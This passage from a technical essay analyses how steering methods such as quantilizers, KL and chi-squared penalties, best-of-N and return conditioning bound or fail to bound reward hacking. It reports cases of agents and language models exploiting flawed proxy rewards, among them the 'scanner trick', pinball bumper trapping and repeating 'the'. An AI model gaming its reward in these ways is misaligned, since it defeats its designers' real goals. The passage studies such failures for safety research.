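The same arithmetic is reassuring about safety when the base distribution is good. If the odds against the scanner trick are a trillion to one, the chance that it appears among 100 samples is about one in ten billion. A program would need around a trillion samples before it could expect to see the trick.

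Conditioning doesn't have this limit, because generating a plan takes the same compute whether the designers type in 4 or 400. A prompt can also filter very strongly. If only one human text in a billion begins with the words of the prompt, using that prompt already amounts to about 30 bits of optimization. So Jermyn's concern about power and safety applies most strongly to methods like conditioning, which avoid his concern about compute.

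A commenter on the essay replied that planning by sampling should be compared, as Marks did, with an agent that searches without restriction. The commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to be fairly unimportant in practice, and worried more that the training distribution might be unsafe to begin with. Repeated sampling might also be avoidable, for example by training a second model on the filtered outputs.

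That comparison is useful for choosing between a sampled planner and an unrestricted optimizer. Jermyn's trade-off matters when deciding how hard to steer a sampled planner, because each increase in steering removes some of the original protection.

Jermyn was also unconvinced by Marks's idea of raising the model's abilities gradually through retraining. He thought it was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

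### Where the two views part

Marks and Jermyn agree on quite a lot. Both expect unsteered samples to be about as safe as the people the model imitates, and both expect the protection to weaken as designers ask for rarer plans. How much protection remains at useful levels of steering depends on four questions:

- **If a planner stays close to the behavior model, what does that guarantee?** A small average change in the distribution of plans might still make one rare and terrible plan much more likely. The mathematical guarantee for quantilizers also requires a limit on the harm that the reward fails to count, and Jermyn doubted that anyone could establish a useful limit.
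- **How wrong can the reward be?** If the worst plans score only a little higher than they should, moderate steering will rarely favor them. If a few score enormously higher, like the scanner trick, even a little steering may be too much.
- **How faithfully does the model reproduce the people it imitates?** Odds of a trillion to one help only if the trained model really assigns them. The demonstrators may never have done something harmful, but a model that has learned from a limited number of recordings can still give it a much higher probability than they would.
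- **Do real planners stay close when designers push them?** A planner that receives a request for an unprecedented return might produce an unprecedented plan. It might also ignore the request and do roughly what the best demonstrators did.

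## What closeness to the behavior model guarantees in mathematics

The safety a planner gets from staying close to the behavior model depends on how its designers measure closeness. If the behavior model produces a disastrous plan once in a million samples, and steering makes no plan more than 100 times likelier, the planner produces the disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 samples. If the designers instead limit only the KL divergence, to the highest value the 100-fold cap would allow, the planner can choose the disastrous plan 38% of the time.

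The KL divergence is still the measure that many training methods penalize, so it helps to know exactly what the penalty does.

### What a KL penalty produces

Designers who use a KL penalty look for the planner that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(steered ‖ base)

The number β is the least increase in average reward that justifies moving one nat further from the behavior model. With β = 2, that increase is two points.

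Without the penalty, the best planner always picks the single highest-scoring plan. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best planner samples from the *tilted distribution*, which multiplies the base probability of each plan by the exponential of its scaled reward:

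P_tilted(plan) = P_base(plan) × exp(reward(plan)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of P_base(plan) × exp(reward(plan)/β) over all plans, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for whole trajectories:

1. Take logarithms of the formula and rearrange it, which gives reward(plan) = β ln[P_tilted(plan)/P_base(plan)] + β ln Z.
2. Put this into the objective for any steered planner. The base probabilities cancel, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(steered ‖ tilted).
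3. The planner has no influence on β ln Z. The remaining divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the planner samples from the tilted distribution, so that planner has the highest score.

It follows that for any two plans A and B,

P_tilted(A)/P_tilted(B) = P_base(A)/P_base(B) × exp[(reward(A) − reward(B))/β]

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) uses this ratio to explain how image generators learn to exploit a flawed reward. If two images are equally likely under the original model, the tilted model favors the one with the higher proxy reward, even if people would think it worse. The ratio also shows how much extra reward it takes to overcome a plan's rarity. A plan that is a million times rarer than another under the original model needs 13.8β more points of reward to become equally likely under the tilted model, because ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8.

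The exponential weighting that Marks trusted least is the case β = 1, where the cart almost always chooses the scanner trick despite its base odds of one in a trillion. Raising β to 20 would make the planner choose the trick only about once in 2,500 plans, but the penalty would also outweigh the differences the designers care about. The weighting would favor a trip that delivers five parcels over one that delivers three by only 11%. No single β suits both the small, real differences in reward between trips and the huge, mistaken reward for the trick.

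### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule updates beliefs in light of evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues showed that the tilted distribution has exactly this form, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(reward/β) in place of the probability of the evidence.

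The evidence is that an imaginary judge accepted the plan. Shifting all the rewards so that the highest is zero leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, and the judge then accepts each plan with probability exp(reward/β). With β = 1, the judge always accepts the best plan, accepts a plan one point worse 37% of the time, and accepts one five points worse 0.7% of the time. If a program draws plans from the behavior model and keeps only those the judge accepts, the accepted plans follow the tilted distribution.

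Conditioning on a threshold is stricter than KL-penalized training, because it accepts every plan that reaches the threshold and rejects all the others. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Conditioning removes every reply that contains a curse and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Both methods update the same prior, but they differ in how they treat the reward.

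*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as setting the strength of the update, which ranges from a modest change in the model's behavior when the penalty is strong to the change that near-certain evidence would produce when it is weak. This reading explains why a penalized planner keeps some of the variety of the recorded behavior, but it is no reason to think the planner is safe. Strong enough evidence can overturn any nonzero prior, and the evidence here is a proxy reward that may be wrong.

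### Limits on a rare disaster

Suppose the plans that would be disastrous have a total probability of p under the base distribution. How likely can steering make them?

A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of plans makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the behavior model. If the behavior model produces a disastrous plan with probability p, the quantilizer therefore does so with probability at most p/q. This bound holds however highly the reward scores disastrous plans, because in the worst case they all fall in the top fraction.

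Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, states that an agent choosing from the top 10% of the base distribution has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For an agent choosing from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected reward. If no plan may become more than 100 times likelier than in the base distribution, a strategy maximizes expected reward by giving the highest-scoring plans that full increase until their probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

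The limit also addresses a common worry about satisficers, that one might build an unrestricted optimizer to get a good enough result. A quantilizer could also choose this plan, but if the plan's base probability is tiny, quantilizing can make it at most 1/q times as likely.

Conditioning on a reward above some threshold is quantilization with q equal to the base probability of passing the threshold. But the designers choose the threshold and may not know how small q is. When they require a return of 400 from the cart, nearly all qualifying plans use the scanner trick, so p/q is about 0.999 and the guarantee gives almost no protection.

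For best of N, a disaster can happen only if at least one of the N draws is disastrous, which has a probability of at most Np. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each plan when no two plans score the same:

P_best of N(plan) = F^N − G^N

F is the chance that one draw from the base scores no higher than a given plan, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. F − G is the plan's base probability, and the chance that best of N picks the plan, F^N − G^N, is at most N times that. Best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, since neither can make a plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base.

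Beirami and colleagues also showed that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had used as the exact KL divergence of best of N, is only an upper bound. The formula gives about 3.6 nats for N = 100 and grows without limit as N increases. For the carts that pass a pillar on either side equally often, picking the better-scoring side produces a KL divergence of at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for any number of draws.

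Now suppose the designers know only that the planner's KL divergence is at most K. Let s be the steered probability of a disaster. Sorting all plans into just two groups, disastrous and not, can only lower the divergence, so

K ≥ s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] ≥ s ln(1/p) − ln 2

and therefore

s ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

This limit depends on p only through a logarithm, so making the disaster a thousand times rarer in the base, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the limit by only a third.

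### Why the same divergence allows such different risks

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from the behavior model of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the behavior model produces a disastrous plan with probability p = one in a million, the quantilizer chooses one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. A limit of 4.6 nats on KL divergence alone would allow a probability of up to about 0.38.

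One planner that does this chooses the disaster 38% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the behavior model. The disaster has become about 380,000 times likelier, but the divergence includes only the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 12.9. Weighted by the 38% chance of choosing the disaster, this contributes 4.9 nats. The other plans have become less likely, which brings the total down to 4.6.

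The quantilizer has the same KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the behavior model, but it makes each plan it might choose exactly 100 times likelier, so no plan's probability can rise by more than that. A limit on the KL divergence restricts only an average of the logarithms of these ratios. A planner can meet it by making one plan far more likely while barely changing most of its behavior.

An ordinary objective can also produce such a planner. If the proxy scores the disaster 13.3β points above the other plans, which all score the same, then the planner with the highest penalized reward chooses the disaster 38% of the time. To match the quantilizer's guarantee that the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 with a KL budget alone, the designers would have to limit the budget to about 0.00036 nats, which leaves almost no room to improve on the recorded behavior.

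A KL figure alone can therefore obscure how safe a planner is, as well as how dangerous it is. The KL divergence of best of 100 from the behavior model is at most 3.6 nats, and that bound by itself allows up to a 31% chance of choosing the disaster. Taking into account how best of 100 picks its plans lowers the limit to one in 10,000.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that training language models with an explicit KL penalty yielded more proxy reward, but no more true reward, than stopping training once it reached the same divergence.

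### An example with three plans

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a tilted model produces bad results. The example is about a language model's possible answers, but it works equally well for plans. Plans A and B each have a base probability of 0.49, and plan C has 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature on which plan C scores very highly, so the proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

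This looks like a good proxy. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88 over plans drawn from the base distribution. It ranks the plans correctly except that it puts the worst one narrowly first, and that plan appears in only one draw out of 50.

Gans showed that average true quality starts at 0.743 and ends at 0.4 as β approaches zero. Calculating the tilted distribution at some values in between shows that quality rises before it falls:

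| β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average proxy | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | under 0.001 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | under 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

At first the tilt mostly replaces plan B with plan A, which improves true quality until it peaks at about 0.86, near β = 0.035. By β = 0.02, plan B has almost disappeared, and raising the proxy further requires replacing A with C. From there to β = 0.01, the proxy rises by only 0.003 and the divergence by only 0.21 nats, but the chance of the worst plan more than doubles. Designers who watched only the proxy and the divergence would see nothing wrong. This is overoptimization, and it happens here even though the reward is bounded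 and its errors are modest.

Selection shows the same pattern. In this example, average true quality is 0.84 for best of 4, 0.81 for best of 10, and 0.47 for best of 100, which is well below the unsteered model's average.

A quantilizer does better than the tilted distribution as long as the fraction it keeps, q, is large. With q = 0.5, it chooses the bad plan, C, only 4% of the time and reaches 0.88. With q = 0.1, it chooses C 20% of the time and still reaches 0.80. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can never use more than 2.3 nats. The tilted distribution in the last row of the table uses that amount and chooses C 69% of the time. But with q = 0.02, the quantilizer always chooses C. C's base probability p then equals q, so the limit p/q is 1 and gives no protection.

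### Penalties that react to large density ratios

A KL penalty allows extreme increases in the probability of single plans because it counts them by their logarithm. Several researchers have therefore tried the *chi-squared divergence*, which squares the change in each density ratio:

χ²(steered ‖ base) = ½ × average over base plans of (density ratio − 1)²

Under this penalty, making one plan 380,000 times likelier is enormously expensive. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the planner that maximizes average reward minus β times this divergence:

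P_steered(plan) = P_base(plan) × max{(reward(plan) − λ)/β, 0}

The number λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A plan's density ratio now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially, and plans that score below λ get zero probability. If rewards run from 0 to R, no density ratio can be much above R/β.

In the cart example, with β = 1 and ordinary trips all returning about 4, the chi-squared penalty makes the scanner trick about 397 times likelier, so it happens once in 2.5 billion plans. Under the KL penalty with the same β, the trick gains a factor of e^396. In the three-plan example, the chi-squared penalty gives a true quality of 0.871, 0.861 and 0.842 at the three values of β in the table. The two penalties measure different things, so equal values of β are not equally strong. A small enough β still leads the chi-squared planner to plan C, but much more gradually than the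 KL planner.

The chi-squared divergence also has a direct link to the risk of disaster. It limits the average density ratio over the plans the steered planner chooses, and if that average is at most C, the chance of a disaster is at most the square root of C × p. With p at one in a million, the three kinds of limit compare like this:

| What the designers limit | Limit | Highest chance of disaster |
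|---|---|---|
| The density ratio of every plan | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The average density ratio | 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| The average logarithm of the density ratio (KL) | ln 100, or 4.6 nats | About 38 in 100 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 reaches all three limits exactly, so it would pass whichever of the three tests the designers chose, but other planners might pass only the last one.

Huang and colleagues wanted to know how good a result any method can guarantee when the reward is imperfect. They measured the error of the proxy by its average squared error on samples from the base, written ε². They also used *coverage*, which describes how well the base distribution represents the good behavior that designers hope to get. If the desired plans make up one base sample in 100, the coverage number C is about 100. They proved that for every method there is some case where it falls short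 of the desired behavior by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

With a typical error of 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, and C = 100, the floor is 0.125. More computing power can't lower it, because it comes from not knowing which high scores are mistakes. The floor rises as the behavior the designers want becomes rarer.

They then worked out how far best of N can fall short. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their limit is

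R × C/N + √(N × ε²)

As N grows, the first part shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good plan, and the second part grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. They proved that the harm from large N is real and not a weakness of the proof. They also found that best of N can fail to reach the best possible guarantee even with the ideal N. It can come close when no desired plan is much more likely under the desired behavior than under the base, which is a stronger condition than good coverage on average.

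The alternative method draws from the chi-squared distribution. It generates a batch of candidates, uses their scores to estimate λ, and then accepts candidates at random with probability proportional to their new weight. This takes roughly R/β draws, and more draws do not weaken the guarantee. Doing the same for the tilted distribution could take around exp(R/β) draws, which is about 485 million instead of a few dozen when R is 20 times β. On a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best of N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of the new method leveled off. Designers still have to choose β, and the ideal value depends on the coverage and the error of the reward, which they may not know.

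He and colleagues keep the form of the KL penalty but apply it to only some samples. They argue that penalizing every sample keeps the model close to a mediocre base, and that only samples with misleadingly high rewards need the penalty. Their method ranks each generated image by the proxy and by two other reward models, and penalizes the images that the proxy ranks much higher than the others do. In their experiments, penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking. This lets the model improve on the base but makes the method less safe, because an image or plan that all three reward models rank too high gets no penalty, however rare it was in the base distribution.

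### What the limits assume

All these limits are multiples of the behavior model's probability of producing a disaster, so they guarantee less when that probability is higher. If the model would produce a disaster once in 1,000 plans instead of once in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose it 10% of the time. The probability also has to be the trained model's, not just the demonstrators'.

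A limit on probability does not limit the damage either. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may have 100 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and if the base has a tiny chance of a vast loss, 100 times that could be unacceptable. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states precisely what the designers must assume. He splits true utility into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive, and its average over the demonstrations is no worse than −k, then

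average true utility ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

Suppose the demonstrated cart trips lose an average of 0.05 parcels each to breakage that the scanner doesn't detect. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then loses at most 0.5 parcels per trip on average. With q = 0.01, it could lose 5, which may be more than it gains from the stricter selection. *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption about the average by arguing that teachers may forget to include some failures in the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

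The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be a large benefit as well as a large harm. For example, half the demonstrated trips might gain 100 points of customer goodwill while the other half, which are rushed, lose 100, so the hidden part averages zero. But if the rushed trips also scan the most parcels, a quantilizer that keeps the top half will choose only rushed trips and lose 100 points on each. Carey proved that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

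He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the proxy rewarded Hopper, a one-legged robot, for leaning forward, but the designers wanted it to move forward and stay up. An agent trained only on the proxy leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, the optimizer could trap the ball between two bumpers and score forever. Quantilizers beat the pure optimizers on true utility in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation on Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. The guarantee applied only to pinball, and it limits how badly things can go but doesn't ensure an improvement on the demonstrators.

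Carey suggests that practice may also depart from theory because his quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of recordings and only approximated the distribution in the proofs. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and choosing a good one but failing to sample from it. The limits on density ratios do not cover the second failure.

Best of N comes closest to meeting this requirement, because it draws its plans from the behavior model and leaves them unchanged. Conditioning meets it only if the network has learned the right distribution for the requested return, which is doubtful when few or no recordings reached that return. The guidance procedure does not cap the density ratio of the resulting plan. The decision transformers that Chen and colleagues built for robots output a single estimated action instead of a sample. When actions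 vary continuously, any single action has a base probability of zero, so its density ratio is infinite and none of the limits apply.

Finally, the limits cover a single draw of a whole plan, and an agent that keeps replanning makes many draws.

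## When errors in the reward have heavy tails

How hard designers can safely steer toward a proxy reward depends on how quickly its errors become rarer as they get larger. The proxy reward of any plan splits into two parts:

proxy reward = true utility + error

The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive number a. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. A scanner that occasionally reads a label twice makes light-tailed errors, because a trip's count can be far off only if many misreads happen on the same trip. A scanner that sometimes jams and keeps counting until somebody notices may make heavy-tailed errors, because a single jam can add ten false parcels or ten thousand.

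Errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 exceed 10 about once in 10^23 plans. If the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x³ instead, errors above 10 occur once in 1,000 plans, and errors above 100 once in a million. Designers who checked a hundred plans would probably see no error above 10 in either case.

### A high score at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some planner gets an average proxy reward as high as anyone likes while its KL divergence from the base is as small as anyone likes. They build it as follows:

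1. Choose a very high score t and a number c smaller than t.
2. Raise the total probability of the plans that score above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another.
3. Scale down all the other plans to make room.

The plans above t each score more than t, so together they add at least c/t × t = c to the average, whatever t is. Their contribution to the divergence is about

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P_base(score above t)]

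The logarithm grows as t rises, because such scores become rarer. But with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so dividing by t takes the whole expression to zero. Here is the calculation for c = 10 when the base chance of a score above t is 1/t³:

| t | Base chance of a score above t | Steered chance | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 1.5 | 0 |
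| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |

Larger values of c work too. With c = 1,000 and t = 1 billion, the average proxy reward is about 1,500 and the divergence is about 0.00005 nats.

Kwa and his coauthors also proved that a small KL divergence can barely raise the average of a light-tailed quantity. If utility is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy can therefore rise without limit while utility ends up no higher than the base average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, because they proved only that the steering doesn't raise utility. The planner in the last row behaves like the behavior model 99.9% of the time, so its average plan is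 much worse than the base average only if the remaining 0.1% of plans do enormous damage.

The construction also works for agents that choose one action at a time, as long as each action has a predictable result and the return depends only on the final state. A language model adding words to a text fits that description. But a limit on density ratios would rule out the construction, because at t = 1,000 it makes every plan above the threshold 10 million times more likely, even though the divergence is only 0.15 nats.

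Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit. Suppose both are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 for utility and 1 for error. The tilted distribution with β = 1 then gains 4 points of utility and 1 point of error, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. Halving β doubles both gains and quadruples the divergence, so utility still makes up four-fifths of the gain in proxy reward, as it does for any β.

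### Asking for an ever higher return

One might hope that this is a quirk of the KL divergence, and that planners which condition on a return escape it. Kwa and colleagues showed that they don't. They considered an agent that picks at random from the plans whose proxy reward is at least t, and asked what happens to average utility as t rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of utility, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, average utility falls back to the base average. If the error is independent and its tail shrinks fast enough, as a normal error's does, average utility grows without limit. (Both results need slightly stronger conditions on the tails than the definitions above.)

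A plan can reach a high threshold by being very good or by being badly overrated. Suppose utility is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the designers require a score of at least 20. A plan would reach that score on utility alone about once in 10^23 draws. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an ordinary plan would reach it through error about once in 8,000 draws. Nearly all the plans that pass are therefore ordinary ones with huge errors, and passing the filter gives almost no information about a plan's utility.

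This table gives the average utility of the plans that pass, first with a normal error of standard deviation 1 and then with the heavy-tailed error:

| Lowest proxy reward accepted | Average utility, light-tailed error | Average utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 5 is worth using in both cases. With the heavy-tailed error, asking for more does the damage.

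The result applies to any planner that learns the relation between plans and recorded returns well and is then asked for a very high return. That includes decision transformers, return-conditioned diffusion planners, and quantilizers that keep a smaller and smaller fraction of plans. A quantilizer's cap on density ratios still limits how likely a disaster can become, but quantilizing stops adding utility. The theorem also supports the advice to ask for returns that demonstrators often reached, because utility falls only as the threshold moves far into the tail.

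The same researchers found a similar pattern when they simulated best-of-N selection, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 runs per setting. Where the error had a finite standard deviation, they gave utility twice that standard deviation, so that in ordinary use most of the variation in the proxy came from utility. With normal errors, utility rose steadily with N. With three moderately heavy-tailed kinds of error and two kinds of utility, it rose and then declined in all six combinations, and in five of them the decline began at around 100 or 1,000 draws. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, utility never rose noticeably above zero.

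### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

The theorems matter in practice only if real reward errors have heavy tails. Kwa's team tested two reward models, networks trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a chatbot with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed or at least light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

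Sampling rarely finds the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The worst one they found was so improbable that a chatbot producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, and its reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. Conditioning would gain far more reward for the same divergence. There are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so a stronger search might find worse ones.

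The researchers had to create a heavy-tailed error themselves to observe the failure. They treated one reward model as the true utility, added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", and used the sum as the proxy reward. They then trained a small language model on this proxy, adjusting the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers note that limiting the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this.

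They also acknowledge that the theorems don't show training will find the planners with tiny divergence and huge reward, which are one family among many that score well. When designers subtract a KL penalty, reward and divergence will more likely both grow, and utility may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence at a fixed value. An agent under such a cap can make its exploits larger either by exploiting less often or by letting the quality of its other behavior slip, and once the proxy reward is large, letting quality slip loses it less reward. They argue this informally and offer no proof.

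The reassuring result about light-tailed errors assumes that errors are independent of utility, and this is its weakest part. Suppose utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Errors are normal and average zero at every level of utility, but only ordinary plans have them, and their standard deviation is 2. No plan is overrated on average and no tail is heavy. But reaching a proxy reward of 10 takes a ten-standard-deviation utility or only about a five-standard-deviation error, so asking for very high scores again returns ordinary plans. Light tails are therefore reassuring only when the designers also know which plans the errors affect.

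### How utility rose and fell in experiments

The classic measurement of overoptimization is older than these theorems, and it suggests that independence does fail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, steered GPT-3 models toward the proxies, and tracked the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, they found

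gold reward = d(a − b × d) for best of N

gold reward = d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

Both curves rise and then fall. For best of N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). The whole gain is gone at four times the peak's divergence for best of N and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

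Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. A larger language model did not help in the same way. With language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the proxy overstated the gold reward by almost the same amount. In this test, a better model of human text gave no extra protection against a faulty reward, though two sizes are limited evidence.

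Independent normal errors cannot make true reward fall as proxy reward rises, because a fixed share of each extra point of proxy reward would be real. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Kwa's team reads the result similarly. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they suspect that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

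*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined three methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Quality still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of the training data. Larger models did hold up better here. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that earlier work usually treats the proxy as fixed, and it treats the amount of preference data as a budget separate from divergence. More data can make the proxy more accurate without moving the planner further from the base.

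Gao's team listed decision transformers among the methods they had not tested. They suggested conditioning the model on each proxy score in turn and measuring the resulting gold score, which would produce the same kind of curve for a planner that conditions on return.

### Whether to fix the reward or the measure of closeness

One response is to keep the planner close to the base but measure closeness differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced the KL penalty with Rényi divergences, which are more sensitive to large density ratios. One of these divergences is the logarithm of the average density ratio, so it is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. They made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerates the extremes and leaves the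 ranking unchanged. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off under the Rényi penalties. They found the same difference when they trained a model to search for nonsensical token sequences that a real reward model overrates.

They also proved that bounding a Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise. The proof covers tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which can be heavier than exponential. It does not cover tails like 1/x³, or any of the heavy-tailed errors in the best-of-N simulations.

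A simpler bound applies to errors with a finite standard deviation. If the average density ratio is at most C, the average error can rise by at most its standard deviation times √(C − 1). The 1/x³ error has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so with C = 100 it can add at most 8.6 points. A limit of 100 would exclude the KL construction at t = 1,000, which has an average density ratio of 100,000. The bound gives no limit for Lévy errors, which have no finite standard deviation. Limiting the rise in error also doesn't guarantee that utility rises.

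Other researchers penalize divergence only where they distrust the reward. He and colleagues trained a diffusion model to render requested text legibly in images, scoring it with text-recognition software. With no penalty, the text score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images' rating from a separate model of human preferences fell from 9.70 to 8.11. With a KL penalty on every image, the rating was 9.89, but the text score reached only 0.86. With their selective penalty, the text score reached 0.92 and the rating was 9.75. On a second task, which rewards images for containing the right objects in the right places, the selective penalty matched the unpenalized score of 0.95, but the rating fell to 9.27, so some reward hacking remained.

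The uniform penalty also suppressed useful new behavior. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the model with the selective penalty was asked for ten and drew exactly ten 38% of the time, compared with 9% under a strong uniform penalty and 1% for the original model. The selective penalty left this much room for change partly because the reference model was periodically replaced with the current one, so the penalty limited change within each stage of training but not the total distance from the original.

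Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure closeness to the data that trained the reward model. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in that data. During reinforcement learning, any token it considers unsupported by the data gets the lowest possible value, and all other tokens keep their normal value. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of answer pairs when the answers contained only supported tokens and 58.1% otherwise, where guessing would give 50%. The method kept improving the gold reward at divergences where models trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse. The researchers acknowledge that it does not correct errors inside the reward model's training data.

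Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, went furthest and dropped closeness altogether. They start with an ordinary reward model, let it pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and retrain it to score its own picks lower relative to typical answers while still agreeing with the human preferences in the data. Repeating this lowers the score of answers that the data give no good reason to rate highly. They then trained a model to summarize posts, with and without a KL penalty, and had another language model compare its summaries with human ones:

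| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Preferred 40.2% of the time, at 9.2 nats | 7.2%, at 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0%, at 11.6 nats | 40.8%, at 114.0 nats |

With the pessimistic reward, removing the penalty did better than keeping it, which is good evidence that a large divergence need not mean bad behavior. It is weaker evidence that fixing the reward works better than limiting divergence, because the ordinary reward with a penalty came within 0.6 points of the best result. The guarantee behind the method also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the true reward is one the model could have learned, and that the data cover the behavior the designers want.

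At 114 nats, the limits on rare disasters are too weak to be useful. Any protection has to come from the reward model, which learned its pessimism from mistakes found among 64 samples at a time. An overrated answer that the base model gives once in a billion tries would almost certainly never appear in that training, so its score falls only if the pessimism happens to generalize to it.

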